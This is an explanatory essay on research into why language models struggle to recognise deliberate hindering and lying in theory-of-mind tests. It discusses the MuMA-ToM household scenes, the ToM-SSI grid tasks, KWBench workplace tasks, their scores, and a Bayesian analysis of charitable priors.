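# Why language models find adversarial and hindering intentions harder to infer than helpful ones

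## Helping, hindering and failed help

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what another agent believes, wants and intends. In tests of this ability, language models find it unusually hard to recognise that one person is trying to obstruct another. They tend to recognise help more reliably, and they often mistake a deliberate lie for a sincere attempt to help.

Shi, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested people and models on simulated household scenes in *MuMA-ToM*. One scene shows most of the difficulty. Kevin asks Jessica where the magazine is, and she tells him to look in the bedroom cabinet. He opens the cabinet and finds it empty. Jessica may have lied to him, or she may have been mistaken.

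### What Jessica wants and what she believes

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked what chimpanzees understand about other minds. They said an individual has a theory of mind if it attributes mental states to itself and to others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because attributing them helps predict behaviour. Everyone who watches Kevin come back empty-handed sees the same events, but has to infer what Jessica believed and wanted.

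A social goal is what one agent wants for another agent's goal. Kevin's own goal is an object, the magazine. Jessica's social goal concerns whether he gets it: she may want him to find it, want him not to find it, or not care. Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder*, gave this idea a mathematical form, in which a helper acts to raise another agent's chance of reaching a goal and a hinderer acts to lower it. Applied to Jessica, the formula reads:

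reward to Jessica = ρ × (reward she expects Kevin to get) − (cost to her of acting)

The number ρ measures how much she cares about Kevin's success. It is positive for a helper and negative for a hinderer. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023), which applies the same scheme to animated characters in a kitchen, adds a neutral agent, for whom ρ is zero.

The neutral case matters because Jessica can leave Kevin without the magazine even if she is indifferent to his goal. Suppose she has it in her bag to read on the train. Kevin cannot have it, but she is not trying to make him fail, and she would have taken it even if he had never wanted it. Hindering means acting with the aim that another agent fails, whether or not that agent does fail, which is slightly broader than the everyday sense of the word. If Jessica gives Kevin directions meant to mislead him, but he ignores them and finds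 the magazine on the table, she was still hindering him.

Failed help is an attempt to help that leaves the other agent no better off, usually because the helper has a false belief. For example, Jessica may think the magazine is still in the cabinet where she put it this morning, when someone has since moved it. She could also have a false belief of goal, meaning she is wrong about what Kevin is trying to achieve. Kevin might leave the magazine on the desk to read later, and Jessica might move it to the cabinet because she thinks he wants it put away. Shi and colleagues use a similar case, in which Sarah moves a book that David has just put on a desk. Whether she is helping or hindering him depends on where she thought he wanted the book.

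Deception is saying or doing something to make another agent believe what one thinks is false. Jessica deceives Kevin if she tells him the magazine is in the cabinet while believing it is on the table. She can also deceive him without lying. "I saw it in the cabinet on Monday" may be true and still send Kevin to the wrong room if she moved the magazine on Tuesday. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) calls such a statement a palter. On the traditional definition given there, lying requires a statement that the speaker believes is false, while deceiving does not. Deceiving must succeed, however, so if Jessica lies and Kevin doesn't believe her, she hasn't deceived him. When judging her motive, a failed attempt should count as deception too, because she wants the same thing whether or not he believes her.

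Deception and hindering are easy to confuse because Jessica does both if she is lying about the cabinet. But she can deceive Kevin out of kindness. Suppose he finds the magazine, which has printed one of his poems, and asks her whether the poem is any good. She thinks it is dreadful but says she loves it. She can also hinder him without deceiving him, by locking the cabinet in front of him. Hindering does not require ill will either. If his birthday present is lying next to the magazine, she may want his search to fail and send him to the wrong room out of affection.

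### Why the empty cabinet settles so little

The table below shows each combination of Jessica's social goal and her belief about where the magazine is. We assume that Kevin goes where she sends him, and that she names the place where she thinks the magazine is if she wants to help him, or a different place if she wants to hinder him.

| | Her belief is true | Her belief is false |
|---|---|---|
| **She wants to help** | She names the right place. Kevin finds the magazine. | She names the place where she wrongly thinks it is. Kevin finds nothing: failed help. |
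| **She wants to hinder** | She names a place she knows is wrong. Kevin finds nothing. | She names a place she thinks is wrong. Kevin may find nothing, or he may find the magazine: accidental help. |

Of these possibilities, an empty cabinet rules out only a well-informed helper. A successful search is ambiguous too. In another scene from Shi and colleagues, John asks Mary where he can find the beer, she suggests the coffee table, and he finds it there. Mary may have been helping him, or she may have meant to mislead him, wrongly believing the beer was somewhere else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a similar case from Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*. A prisoner lies to his interrogators by telling them that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, which he believes is false, but the guards find the man there.

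Moral psychologists use a related design, writing stories that vary both what a character believes and what then happens. In one story from *Reasoning supports forgiving accidental harms*, Matilda passes a neighbour's swimming pool as a child is about to dive in. A label has led her to believe he is at the deep end, so she walks by and says nothing, and he breaks his neck on the bottom. If she had known the water was shallow, her silence would look very different, even though everything an observer could see would be the same.

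So the outcome reveals Jessica's intention only to an observer who knows something about her belief. The test question supplies this by asking what she was trying to do *if* she knew what was in the cabinet. In that case, she knew that the magazine was not there and sent Kevin there anyway. She was not helping, and indifference is a poor explanation too, since saying "I don't know" would have taken no more effort. An observer who knows where Jessica thought the magazine was can compare what she said with what she believed, without knowing the outcome. Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) retell the scene in *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* to make this point. Her advice looks like a mistaken attempt to help if she believed that the magazine was in the cabinet, but it suggests misdirection if she believed that it was on the table. They add that giving someone a location is not by itself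 evidence of a helpful intention.

### How an observer infers intention

In ordinary life nobody tells the observer what Jessica believed, so the observer has to weigh competing explanations. The prior is how probable the observer considers an explanation before any evidence comes in. If Jessica is fond of Kevin and rarely plays tricks, a hostile lie starts out improbable. The likelihood is how probable the observed behaviour would be if a given explanation were true. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, multiplies the two, so an explanation ranks high if it was plausible beforehand and made the behaviour likely.

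Without further context, Jessica might say "the cabinet" because she is lying or because she sincerely misremembers. Both explanations fit her answer and the empty cabinet about equally well, so the observer relies on the prior, which favors sincerity. If the observer also knows that Jessica looked inside the empty cabinet a minute earlier, the sincere explanation fits much less well. A helper who had just seen it empty would be unlikely to name it, whereas a hinderer might, so lying can become the more probable explanation despite its lower prior.

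People seem to combine expectation and evidence in roughly this way. In *What Are They Up To?*, Chambon, Domenech and colleagues (2011) showed viewers films of hand movements that stopped early, and varied both how much of the movement they saw and which intention they had reason to expect. In some films, a single hand moved blocks. In others, two players could cooperate or refuse to, and the expectation came from how one player had responded in earlier rounds, in effect a reputation. Both expectation and visual evidence affected viewers' judgements, but expectation counted for more when the intention was social. People, like machines, therefore rely on priors about someone's good or bad will, which is reasonable when evidence is limited.

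The relationship between the people matters too. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026), participants read brief descriptions of everyday encounters and inferred the goals and costs involved. The study's models could explain these inferences only when they explicitly represented the social setting. An observer who learns that Jessica is Kevin's rival for a job, rather than his sister, has good reason to interpret the empty cabinet differently.

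The likelihood itself has to come from somewhere, since few observers keep statistics on what liars say about magazines. The usual answer in cognitive science is inverse planning: inferring mental states by asking which beliefs and goals would best have produced the observed behaviour. Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, describe it as running a model of a roughly rational agent forwards, from beliefs and preferences to action, and then inverting it. For Jessica the forward runs are short:

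- If she wants to help and thinks the magazine is on the table, she says "on the table".
- If she wants to help and thinks it is in the cabinet, she says "in the cabinet".
- If she wants to hinder and thinks it is on the table, she names anywhere else, and the cabinet will do.

She said "in the cabinet", which rules out a helper who thought the object was on the table. She was either trying to help but mistaken, or deliberately hindering, and the observer needs other evidence to tell which.

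Ullman and colleagues tested whether this procedure matches human judgement. Twenty adults watched clips of a large agent and a small one moving around a maze, and judged whether the large one was trying to reach a flower, reach a tree, help the small one or hinder it. Predictions from inverse planning correlated with their judgements at 0.86 for helping and 0.81 for hindering. The correlations were 0.67 and 0.66 for a rival model that used only visible cues, such as the distance between the agents, and this model often failed to distinguish helping from hindering. This is good evidence that people do more than react to surface movement, though the sample was small and the maze very simple. The experimenters also told the viewers that both agents knew the whole layout, so neither agent could be mistaken about where things were, and the kind of failed help that Jessica may have offered could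 not arise.

### The claim about language models

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. It answers a question by extending the text piece by piece, and many current models also take in images and video. To make the model a helpful assistant, developers train it further on examples of good answers and on judgements about which of several answers is better. This training pushes it towards being useful, polite and reluctant to do harm.

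The claim that language models find hindering intentions harder to infer than helpful ones comes from Shi and colleagues' discussion of their results. The models they tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, often failed to distinguish deliberate hindering from attempts to help that failed because of incorrect beliefs. Most of the models could infer what a speaker believed when the question assumed that she was helping, but had consistent trouble when it assumed that she was hindering. In one example, Jessica knows what is in the fridge and sends Michael there for beer, but there is none. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged that she was most likely trying to help, reasoning that she had given him a location when he asked. The claim combines a general weakness on hindering with a more specific tendency to read a lie as sincere, and either could be true without the other.

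One explanation is that models start with a strong expectation of good will. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) and *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) support this, as both found that models attributed kinder and less hostile motives to a whistleblower than human readers did. Another explanation is that hindering takes more steps to infer. A model has to establish what Jessica believed, notice that her words contradict it and work out what she wanted Kevin to do as a result, whereas it can often take an offer of help at face value. The tests may also exaggerate the gap, since a model may fail a question about hindering for reasons that have little to do with motives, such as confusing wording or an object too small to make out in the video.

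## The household test and its scores

Shi and colleagues released *MuMA-ToM* in August 2024. It contains 225 short scenes of two people interacting at home and 900 multiple-choice questions about what those people believe and want. Models' wrong answers to these questions were the first evidence that they struggle to recognise hindering.

### Building a scene

The people are animated figures in VirtualHome, a program that simulates furnished apartments and characters who can walk around, open cabinets and carry things. For each scene, the researchers' software places objects around one of four apartments. It gives each character a starting room, a practical goal such as finding the beer, and a belief about where things are, which may be true, false or completely uncertain. It also sets whether a character wants to help the other, hinder the other or act independently.

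A planning algorithm works out what the characters do. In 150 of the scenes they also talk. If the two are in the same room and the first character is unsure enough about where an object is, he asks the second. She says where she thinks it is if her social goal is to help, and gives an answer that contradicts her own belief if her goal is to hinder. The first character revises his belief and acts on it. GPT-4o rewords the exchange to sound like ordinary conversation.

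Under this rule, either a mistaken helper or a well-informed hinderer can send Kevin to an empty cabinet. It also means a hinderer who speaks in these scenes is always lying. When a model gets such a scene wrong, it may have missed her hostility or only her lie, and the wrong answer is the same in both cases.

In the other 75 scenes, which have no conversation, the software gives both characters the same object to move but different places to put it. It also makes sure the apartment contains only one such object. For example, David puts a book on the desk, and Sarah later carries it to the coffee table.

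To follow a scene, a viewer has to combine a video with a text. When the characters talk, the text gives their conversation and the video shows what they do. When they are silent, the text describes one part of the event and the video shows the rest. The videos average about 36 seconds and the texts are no longer than a couple of short paragraphs, so viewers have little to remember.

### What the questions take for granted

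The test has three types of question, with 300 of each. Belief questions are about where a character thought an object was, social-goal questions are about whether she was helping, hindering or indifferent, and belief-of-goal questions are about what she thought the other character was trying to achieve. Each question has three possible answers, so guessing would score about 33%.

A scene alone is rarely enough to determine any one of these mental variables, so Shi and colleagues fix the others, either through the question's wording or through what the characters have said, and ask only about that one.

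The wording of the social-goal question about Kevin's magazine establishes what Jessica knew about the cabinet, and her conversation with Kevin shows that she knew what he wanted. The model only has to determine whether the magazine was in the cabinet. If it had been, the right answer would have been that she was helping.

In the belief question about John's beer, Mary tells John that the beer is on the coffee table, and he finds it there. The model has to assume that she has been trying to hinder him and pick the place where she was least likely to believe the beer was. Since a hinderer names a place she thinks is wrong, the answer is the coffee table. To answer correctly, the model has to disregard the fact that her directions worked.

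For belief-of-goal questions, each answer pairs a belief with a social goal. These are the options for Sarah and the book:

- She thought David wanted it on the desk, and moved it to the coffee table to help him.
- She thought he wanted it on the coffee table, and moved it there to hinder him.
- She thought he wanted it on the coffee table, and moved it there to help him.

Only the third option is coherent. The options leave out a fourth story that would fit the scene equally well, in which Sarah knew David wanted the book on the desk and moved it to annoy him. The question therefore tests whether a model can tell which explanation makes sense, without requiring it to work out what Sarah actually intended.

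These stipulations give each question a clear answer, but they also help the model by supplying the decisive fact. A correct answer therefore shows that the model can recognise hindering when given that fact, but not that it can do so unaided. A model that has seen the empty cabinet and still calls Jessica helpful has made a more basic mistake.

### The scores in 2024

To measure human accuracy, Shi and colleagues recruited 18 participants online and drew 90 questions at random from the test. Three people answered each question. On average they were right 93.5% of the time, and the majority answer was right on 98.9% of the questions. Participants found belief questions easiest and belief-of-goal questions hardest.

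The researchers then tested eight models by giving them only the scene and the question, with no extra software to organise their reasoning. Models that could process video saw the whole clip, and the others saw a sample of still frames. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | All | Belief | Social goal | Belief of goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.5 | 98.9 | 94.4 | 87.1 |
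| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56.4 | 78.9 | 43.9 | 46.9 |
| Llava 1.6 34B | 52.8 | 93.6 | 37.2 | 27.5 |
| VideoLlama 2 7B | 51.1 | 70.1 | 45.6 | 37.7 |
| GPT-4o | 50.6 | 67.9 | 39.6 | 44.4 |
| InternVL 2 8B | 50.6 | 62.2 | 44.6 | 45.1 |
| InternVL 2 26B | 46.6 | 59.3 | 44.9 | 35.5 |
| Llava 1.6 13B | 43.7 | 70.2 | 43.2 | 17.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 42.7 | 53.9 | 33.0 | 41.4 |

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did best overall but still scored 37 points below people. On the social-goal questions, which are the most relevant to hindering, no model reached 46%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did no better than guessing.

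Asking the models to think step by step made little difference. It raised Llava 1.6 34B to 46.1% on social goals, the best result of any model answering directly, but lowered GPT-4o to 33.6%. Shi and colleagues also trained VideoLlama 2 on videos of similar household activities, annotated with the characters' actions, but its overall score fell from 51.1% to 37.3%.

The scores of these old models are mainly of historical interest, but they matter here because Shi and colleagues based their conclusions about hindering on them.

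### The missing comparison

Shi and colleagues report two main reasons for the models' poor scores. The first is a failure to understand adversarial behaviour. Most models had trouble with belief questions that assumed hindering, and the failure was even more prominent in the social-goal and belief-of-goal questions. The second is poor vision, since models often missed small or hidden objects.

The researchers do not publish the numbers behind these statements. The score tables in the paper and its supplement separate the three types of question but not helping from hindering, so they do not show how much worse the models did on hindering. The closest thing to a result is a remark in the supplement that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, did poorly on all the questions related to hindering when used as a component of LIMP, the researchers' own method for answering the test.

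The published averages are compatible with very different gaps between models' accuracy on helping and hindering questions. Shi and colleagues say that they balanced cooperative and adversarial behaviour among the correct answers to social-goal questions. If half of those answers are helping and half are hindering, Gemini 1.5 Pro could have scored its 43.9% by getting about 44% of each kind right, which would mean it had no special trouble with hindering. It could also have reached that score by getting about 88% of the helping questions right and none of the hindering ones.

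On the same assumption, a model that treated every speaker as helpful would score about 50%. Every model in the table scored lower, so a tendency to treat speakers as helpful cannot fully explain the low scores. The models must also have misjudged helpers, taken helping or hindering for indifference, or misread the question.

Llava 1.6 34B answered 93.6% of the belief questions correctly. If half of those questions assumed hindering, it must have got at least 87% of that half right, even if all its errors fell there. So this model had little trouble working out what a hinderer believed, whatever was true of most others. But it scored only 37.2% when it had to identify the social goal. Models may have more difficulty recognising that someone is hindering than reasoning about her once they are told so.

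Someone could settle the matter with fairly little work. SCAI-JHU, the Johns Hopkins group behind the test, has put it online with a leaderboard and invites others to submit results. The wording of each belief question shows whether the speaker is helping or hindering, as does the correct answer to each social-goal question. Anyone who runs a model on the questions could therefore separate the helping cases from the hindering ones and report a score for each.

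### Jessica, Michael and the beer

Shi and colleagues give an example instead of a comparison. Jessica sends Michael to a fridge that she knows has no beer. The task is to choose the *least* likely of three statements: that she was indifferent to Michael's goals, that she was trying to prevent him from finding the beer, or that she was trying to help him find it. The right answer is that she was trying to help.

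Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the second statement, that she was trying to prevent him, although its explanation rated helping as most likely because she had answered his question. The explanation also cited Jessica's move to the living room after answering, and the fact that she did not try to stop Michael when he went to the kitchen, as signs that she was happy for him to find the beer. It listed indifference as possible, since she showed no particular wish for him to succeed.

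Shi and colleagues conclude that Gemini did not understand hindering and assumed that anyone who provides information when asked must be trying to help, even if the information is wrong. Gemini's explanation partly supports this. It looked for hindering in Jessica's physical behaviour and did not check whether what she told Michael was true. The question included the fact that she knew what was in the fridge, but Gemini did not use it.

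However, the explanation also gets the events wrong. According to it, Jessica did not "show any disappointment when he finds it", but Michael did not find the beer. If Gemini misread the video as showing beer in the fridge, it was reasonable to conclude that Jessica had helped him, and the error was in perceiving the scene rather than in understanding hindering. But Gemini may instead have assumed that Jessica was helpful and filled in a successful search to match, and the answer does not show which happened.

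The supplement includes a second wrong answer from Gemini, about a carrot that Mary says is in the microwave. Shi and colleagues attribute this error to vision because Gemini could not identify the carrot. But Gemini gave much the same reasoning as in its first wrong answer, that Mary was being cooperative because she responded directly to Michael's question. Since a failure to understand hindering and a failure to see a carrot can produce such similar explanations, individual examples are weak evidence for either.

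### Newer models

Liao and colleagues published new scores in October 2026. They were testing their own method for reasoning about mental states, and for comparison they had several models answer the questions directly. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 84.67% of the social-goal questions right and 85.45% of all questions.

In *UserHarness*, Qian, Liu and Ji (2026) had run the same model in May, again as a comparison for their own method, and it scored only 75.67%. They tested seven other models the same way and reported overall scores. The table combines the direct results from both studies.

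| | Study | Belief | Social goal | Belief of goal | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Liao and colleagues | 89.67 | 84.67 | 82.00 | 85.45 |
| GPT-4o | Liao and colleagues | 85.33 | 57.00 | 48.33 | 63.55 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Liao and colleagues | 65.33 | 53.33 | 26.33 | 48.33 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Liao and colleagues | 51.00 | 46.33 | 46.00 | 47.78 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Qian and colleagues | – | – | – | 80.78 |
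| GPT-5.4 | Qian and colleagues | – | – | – | 75.67 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Qian and colleagues | – | – | – | 69.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | Qian and colleagues | – | – | – | 60.44 |
| Qwen3-14B | Qian and colleagues | – | – | – | 56.44 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Qian and colleagues | – | – | – | 46.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qian and colleagues | – | – | – | 44.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qian and colleagues | – | – | – | 42.33 |

The most likely reason for the ten-point difference in GPT-5.4's scores is that the two teams gave it different accounts of the scenes. Liao and colleagues combined the text with the events of the video into a single chronological record of what each character did and said. Qian and colleagues used only text, which they note gives a model less information than methods that also draw on the video.

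Missing facts cannot be the full explanation, though. When Qian and colleagues had GPT-5.4 use their own method, which makes the model track what each character has seen and believes, it reached 95.89% on the same text. They had adapted the method to this test, but GPT-5.4 could hardly have scored so well if the text left out the facts that most questions depend on. The orderly record that Liao and colleagues supplied may have made those facts easier to use.

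Two other possible reasons explain less. Liao and colleagues report 300 questions of each type, whereas Qian and colleagues report 202 belief, 202 social-goal and 496 belief-of-goal questions. GPT-5.4 did worst on belief of goal, so a test with more of those questions should lower its score, but only from 85.45% to about 84.3%. The instructions were not the cause, because both teams used nearly the same wording.

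But the result is sensitive to instructions. GPT-5.4's score dropped from 75.67% to 68.44% when Qian and colleagues told it to assume each answer was true in turn and look for contradictions, and to 64.78% when they told it to keep a written record of the characters' observations, beliefs and goals. A ten-point difference between two laboratories is therefore not very surprising, and neither figure is a precise measure of what GPT-5.4 can do.

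Comparing models within one study is safer. Liao and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 the same kind of input, and GPT-5.4 scored almost 28 points higher on social goals but only about four points higher on belief questions. It was still about ten points below the human participants on social goals and nine points below them on beliefs. In 2024, GPT-4o had trailed people by 55 points on social goals and 31 on beliefs. GPT-5.4's average scores therefore show little of the extra difficulty with social goals seen in 2024.

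Some of the change since 2024 comes from the input rather than the models. GPT-4o's score on social goals rose from 39.6% to 57.0% between the original study and the new one, presumably in part because it no longer had to interpret video frames. It is uncertain how much this helps, because when Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o a correct list of the characters' actions, its overall score rose by less than three points. The human participants watched the videos, whereas GPT-5.4 has been tested only on input in which the videos had already been interpreted for it.

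Liao and colleagues do not report separate scores for helping and hindering either. GPT-5.4 got 46 of the 300 social-goal questions wrong. If half of the questions involve hindering and all 46 errors were on those, it recognised helpers every time and hinderers only 69% of the time. If the errors were evenly spread, there was no gap. A model that does well overall could therefore still have a substantial gap, though not one nearly as large as Gemini 1.5 Pro may have had.

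GPT-5.4 is the newest model with a direct score in either study. Qian and colleagues also used Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only as part of their method, with which each scored almost 96%. Liao and colleagues tested Gemini 3.5 Flash on two other theory of mind tests, but not on the household test.

### Cooperation and obstruction on a grid

Another test does allow a direct comparison between cooperative and obstructive agents. *ToM-SSI* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and Bulling, 2025) places up to four agents on a grid and gives each of them some of four pieces of information. Agents can move around and share information, but only agents in neighbouring squares can hear them. Each scene has a social setting. In one, cooks prepare a dish together, and the pieces of information are ingredients. The test's 6,000 questions are divided equally among five tasks.

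Two of the tasks use the same kind of scene and differ only in what one agent wants. The agents are called Ana, Ben and Cleo here. Ben is missing two of the four ingredients, and Cleo tells him one of them. Ana knows what Ben was missing but is too far away to hear what Cleo says. Ben then walks over to Ana, and the question is what she will tell him.

In the cooperative task, Ana wants the others to learn new information, so she should name one of the two ingredients that Ben was missing. Either counts as correct because she cannot know which of them he has just heard. In the obstructive task, she does not want the others to learn anything new, so she should name the one ingredient that everybody already knows.

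Models first answer a question about who can hear whom and another about what Ana believes. These questions are the same in both tasks, so any difference in accuracy on the final question, about what Ana intends to say, should come from her attitude. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to the final question. It also includes a mixed task, in which the agent wants to inform one person and keep another uninformed. People and o4-mini saw a picture of the grid, and the other models read a version drawn in text characters.

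| | Cooperative | Obstructive | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86.7 | 81.7 | 73.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.5 | 95.2 | 85.2 |
| o4-mini | 95.5 | 86.8 | 74.2 |
| GPT-4o | 97.2 | 74.2 | 55.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86.5 | 76.2 | 30.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 76.5 | 23.5 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 66.0 | 16.5 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.2 | 10.0 | 6.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 51.0 | 27.0 | 23.2 |

GPT-4o scored 23 points lower when Ana was obstructive than when she was cooperative, and GPT-4o mini scored 47 points lower. These gaps may overstate how much harder obstruction is to infer, because the cooperative question is easier to guess. Two of its four answers are correct, so a model that picked at random would score 50%, compared with 25% on the obstructive question. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, scored close to these figures on both questions, which suggests that it was mostly guessing and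 that its 24-point gap is very weak evidence that it finds obstruction harder.

A standard correction for guessing subtracts the chance score and divides by the room left above it:

corrected score = (score − chance) ÷ (100 − chance)

This correction gives GPT-4o about 94% on the cooperative question and 66% on the obstructive one, so a large gap remains. For people, the corrected figures are 73% and 76%, so the apparent advantage for cooperation disappears. That advantage was small even before the correction, since the 20 participants' scores correspond to 52 correct answers out of 60 on the cooperative question and 49 on the obstructive one.

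GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 90B both scored below chance on the obstructive question, so guessing does not explain their results. They may have answered as if Ana would say something useful, even though the instructions said she did not want to, which would be a clear case of a model assuming good will. The published scores cannot confirm this because they do not show which wrong answers the models chose.

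Not every model from 2024 had more trouble with obstruction. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did equally well on both questions, and GPT-4o's gap depended on how it received the scene. When GPT-4o saw a picture of the grid, the gap was only four points, with 90.2% on the cooperative question and 86.2% on the obstructive one.

The mixed task was harder for most of the models. Ana wants Ben to learn something new but wants to keep Cleo from doing so, and Ben and Cleo are standing next to each other. If Ana tells Ben something that Cleo does not know, he may pass it on, so she should tell him something that is new to him but already familiar to Cleo. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 76.2% on simple obstruction but 30.8% on the mixed task. Bortoletto and colleagues read the answers of another model, Llama 3.2 11B, and found that they usually took Ana's attitudes into account. The wrong answers left out the risk that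 Ben would tell Cleo.

The instructions in *ToM-SSI* tell the model that an agent is obstructive, so the model only has to predict what that agent will do. In the household scenes, the model has to infer what Jessica wants from what she does, and this is the step that causes the trouble. The obstructive agents on the *ToM-SSI* grid also obstruct without lying, by offering information that is true but useless. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores show that a model can predict what an obstructive agent would do, but not whether it would recognise one without being told.

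## First view: models expect good will

The simplest explanation for these errors is that a model starts with a strong prior that people mean to help, and the evidence in a scene rarely outweighs it. When Gemini 1.5 Pro judged that Jessica was helping Michael find beer, its main reason was that she had answered his question. That reason is sensible in most of life, where people seldom answer questions in order to mislead.

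If models expect good will, that would explain why they reportedly mistake hinderers for helpers more often than the reverse. Poor perception or careless reasoning alone should produce both mistakes about equally often. The view also fits results from different tasks. Wu and Shi describe the pattern in their whistleblower study as "charitable by default", and research on lie detection describes a truth bias, the tendency to judge statements honest more often than the evidence warrants.

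### Two possible sources

Models may expect good will because of the text they learn from. In manuals, interviews, forums and encyclopaedias, people usually try to answer questions honestly. Fiction has plenty of liars, but the narrator usually exposes them eventually, so a model gets little practice with lies that nobody points out. Maloo (2026) makes a similar argument about professional writing in *KWBench*, a test of models on workplace problems. Business advice and textbook recommendations are common, but warnings that a consultant profits from the recommendation are rarer.

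A model that learned this expectation could be right about the world and still do badly on the household test. Shi and colleagues balanced helping and hindering among the correct answers, so hinderers are far more common in the test's apartments than in most real ones. The human participants answered about 15 questions each and could notice how often the characters lied, but a model that gets each question in a new conversation cannot.

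The other possible source is the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Maloo suggests that when people compare answers, they may rate an answer that warns of an exploitative counterparty lower than one that offers even-handed analysis. If so, training would gradually teach the model to read people charitably. It could also teach the model only to speak charitably, whatever it had concluded about Jessica, which would leave the prior unchanged.

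The evidence for this second source is mostly indirect. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) reports that models play fictional characters less faithfully as the characters become less moral, and attributes this to safety training. But playing a villain and recognising one are different skills, so a model that writes an unconvincing liar could still notice when Jessica lies.

Comparing a model before and after its later training would help to separate the effect of that training from the effect of the text it first learned from. If the text is responsible, the model should already interpret motives charitably before it is trained as an assistant. Wu and Shi found no stronger internal sign of hostile motives in the earlier version of their model than in the finished one. This is some evidence that the text is responsible, though the earlier version's ratings fell in too narrow a range for a useful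 comparison. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* lists both the text and the later training as possible causes of its results and concludes that its data establish neither.

### How charitable a model would have to be

Either source would leave a model with a low prior on hindering. Bayes' rule shows how much a low prior can explain.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that Jessica wants to hinder Kevin and a 90% chance that she wants to help him, leaving indifference aside. If she is helping, she may still be mistaken about the magazine, so give the empty cabinet a probability of 0.2. If she is hindering, give it 0.95, since she might occasionally send him to the right place by accident. These numbers are only illustrative. After Kevin opens the empty cabinet, the probability that she was hindering him is:

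(0.10 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.095 ÷ 0.275 ≈ 35%

The evidence has more than tripled the observer's suspicion, but helping is still the better answer.

The test question then adds that Jessica knows what is in the cabinet. A helper who knows it is empty would send Kevin there only through some slip, such as mishearing what he wanted, so the probability under helping falls to 0.02. If she is hindering and knows the contents, the cabinet she names is sure to be empty, and the probability is 1. The calculation becomes:

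(0.10 × 1) ÷ (0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.02) = 0.100 ÷ 0.118 ≈ 85%

The same observer, with the same charitable prior, should now answer that she was hindering him. An ideal reasoner would still answer "helping" only if its prior on hindering, *p*, were below 0.02 ÷ 1.02, or about 2%, because only then is *p* × 1 less than (1 − *p*) × 0.02. The table shows the result for other priors.

| Prior on hindering | After the empty cabinet | After also learning that she knew |
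|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 98% |
| 25% | 61% | 94% |
| 10% | 35% | 85% |
| 5% | 20% | 72% |
| 2% | 9% | 51% |
| 1% | 5% | 34% |

If a question leaves out what Jessica knew, "helping" is the better answer for any prior probability of hindering below about 17%. A mildly charitable prior could therefore explain a model's answer to that question. It cannot explain errors on the questions Shi and colleagues actually ask, because those specify what she knew.

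A defender of the first view could reply that the prior probability of hindering really is below 2%. This has some plausibility, since probably fewer than one in fifty people would deliberately misdirect a housemate who was looking for a magazine. But the question itself should make an observer suspicious, because it lists hindering as a possible answer and includes what Jessica knew, which would be odd if her good will were beyond doubt. Wu and Shi's model also readily named hostile motives once a story supplied a grudge, so its assumption of good will could at least be corrected.

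The defender could instead dispute the 0.02. If a well-informed helper made such slips one time in ten, the threshold would rise from 2% to about 9%. A model might also overlook the statement about Jessica's knowledge. It would then still use 0.2 and 0.95, and answer "helping" with any prior below 17%. Gemini's explanation of the beer scene, which ignored what Jessica knew, fits this account quite well. A charitable prior would then determine which wrong answer the model gave, but the mistake would come from missing the fact.

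### Workplace problems and the cooperative default

Maloo's *KWBench* (April 2026) offers the broadest evidence that models take other people at their word. Its 223 workplace tasks, 185 from real professional incidents and 38 from existing tests, cover matters such as acquisitions, contract negotiations, office politics and fraud. Most include the documents a professional would have, such as memos, financial data and meeting notes. Maloo gives the model this material and asks for a piece of work without mentioning that anyone may have a hidden motive.

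One task resembles Jessica's scene because it also involves a possible lie. A company has offered a job candidate $180,000 and can go no higher than $195,000. She says she has a competing offer of $210,000, but there are reasons in her file to doubt this. The figure is above the market range for the job, and she has been in the hiring process for five weeks, when competing offers usually force a decision within two or three. She asked about workload rather than pay in her interviews. Maloo says that models accept the $210,000 as genuine and immediately offer $195,000. A good answer would question the competing offer, ask what she cares about and keep the company's limit hidden.

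Each task has 15 yes-or-no criteria, which another model, Gemini 3 Flash, checks one at a time. Five are mandatory, and failing any of them gives a score of zero. Maloo based the mandatory criteria on mistakes predicted in the task's notes before any model attempted it. Every model could run code so that arithmetic would not be the obstacle.

Maloo tested 16 models from 10 organisations, running each three times and keeping its best run. Claude Opus 4.6 came first, meeting all the mandatory criteria on 27.9% of tasks, followed by GPT-5.4 (21.1%), GLM-5 Turbo (20.4%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (15.7%). All 16 models failed the same 107 tasks.

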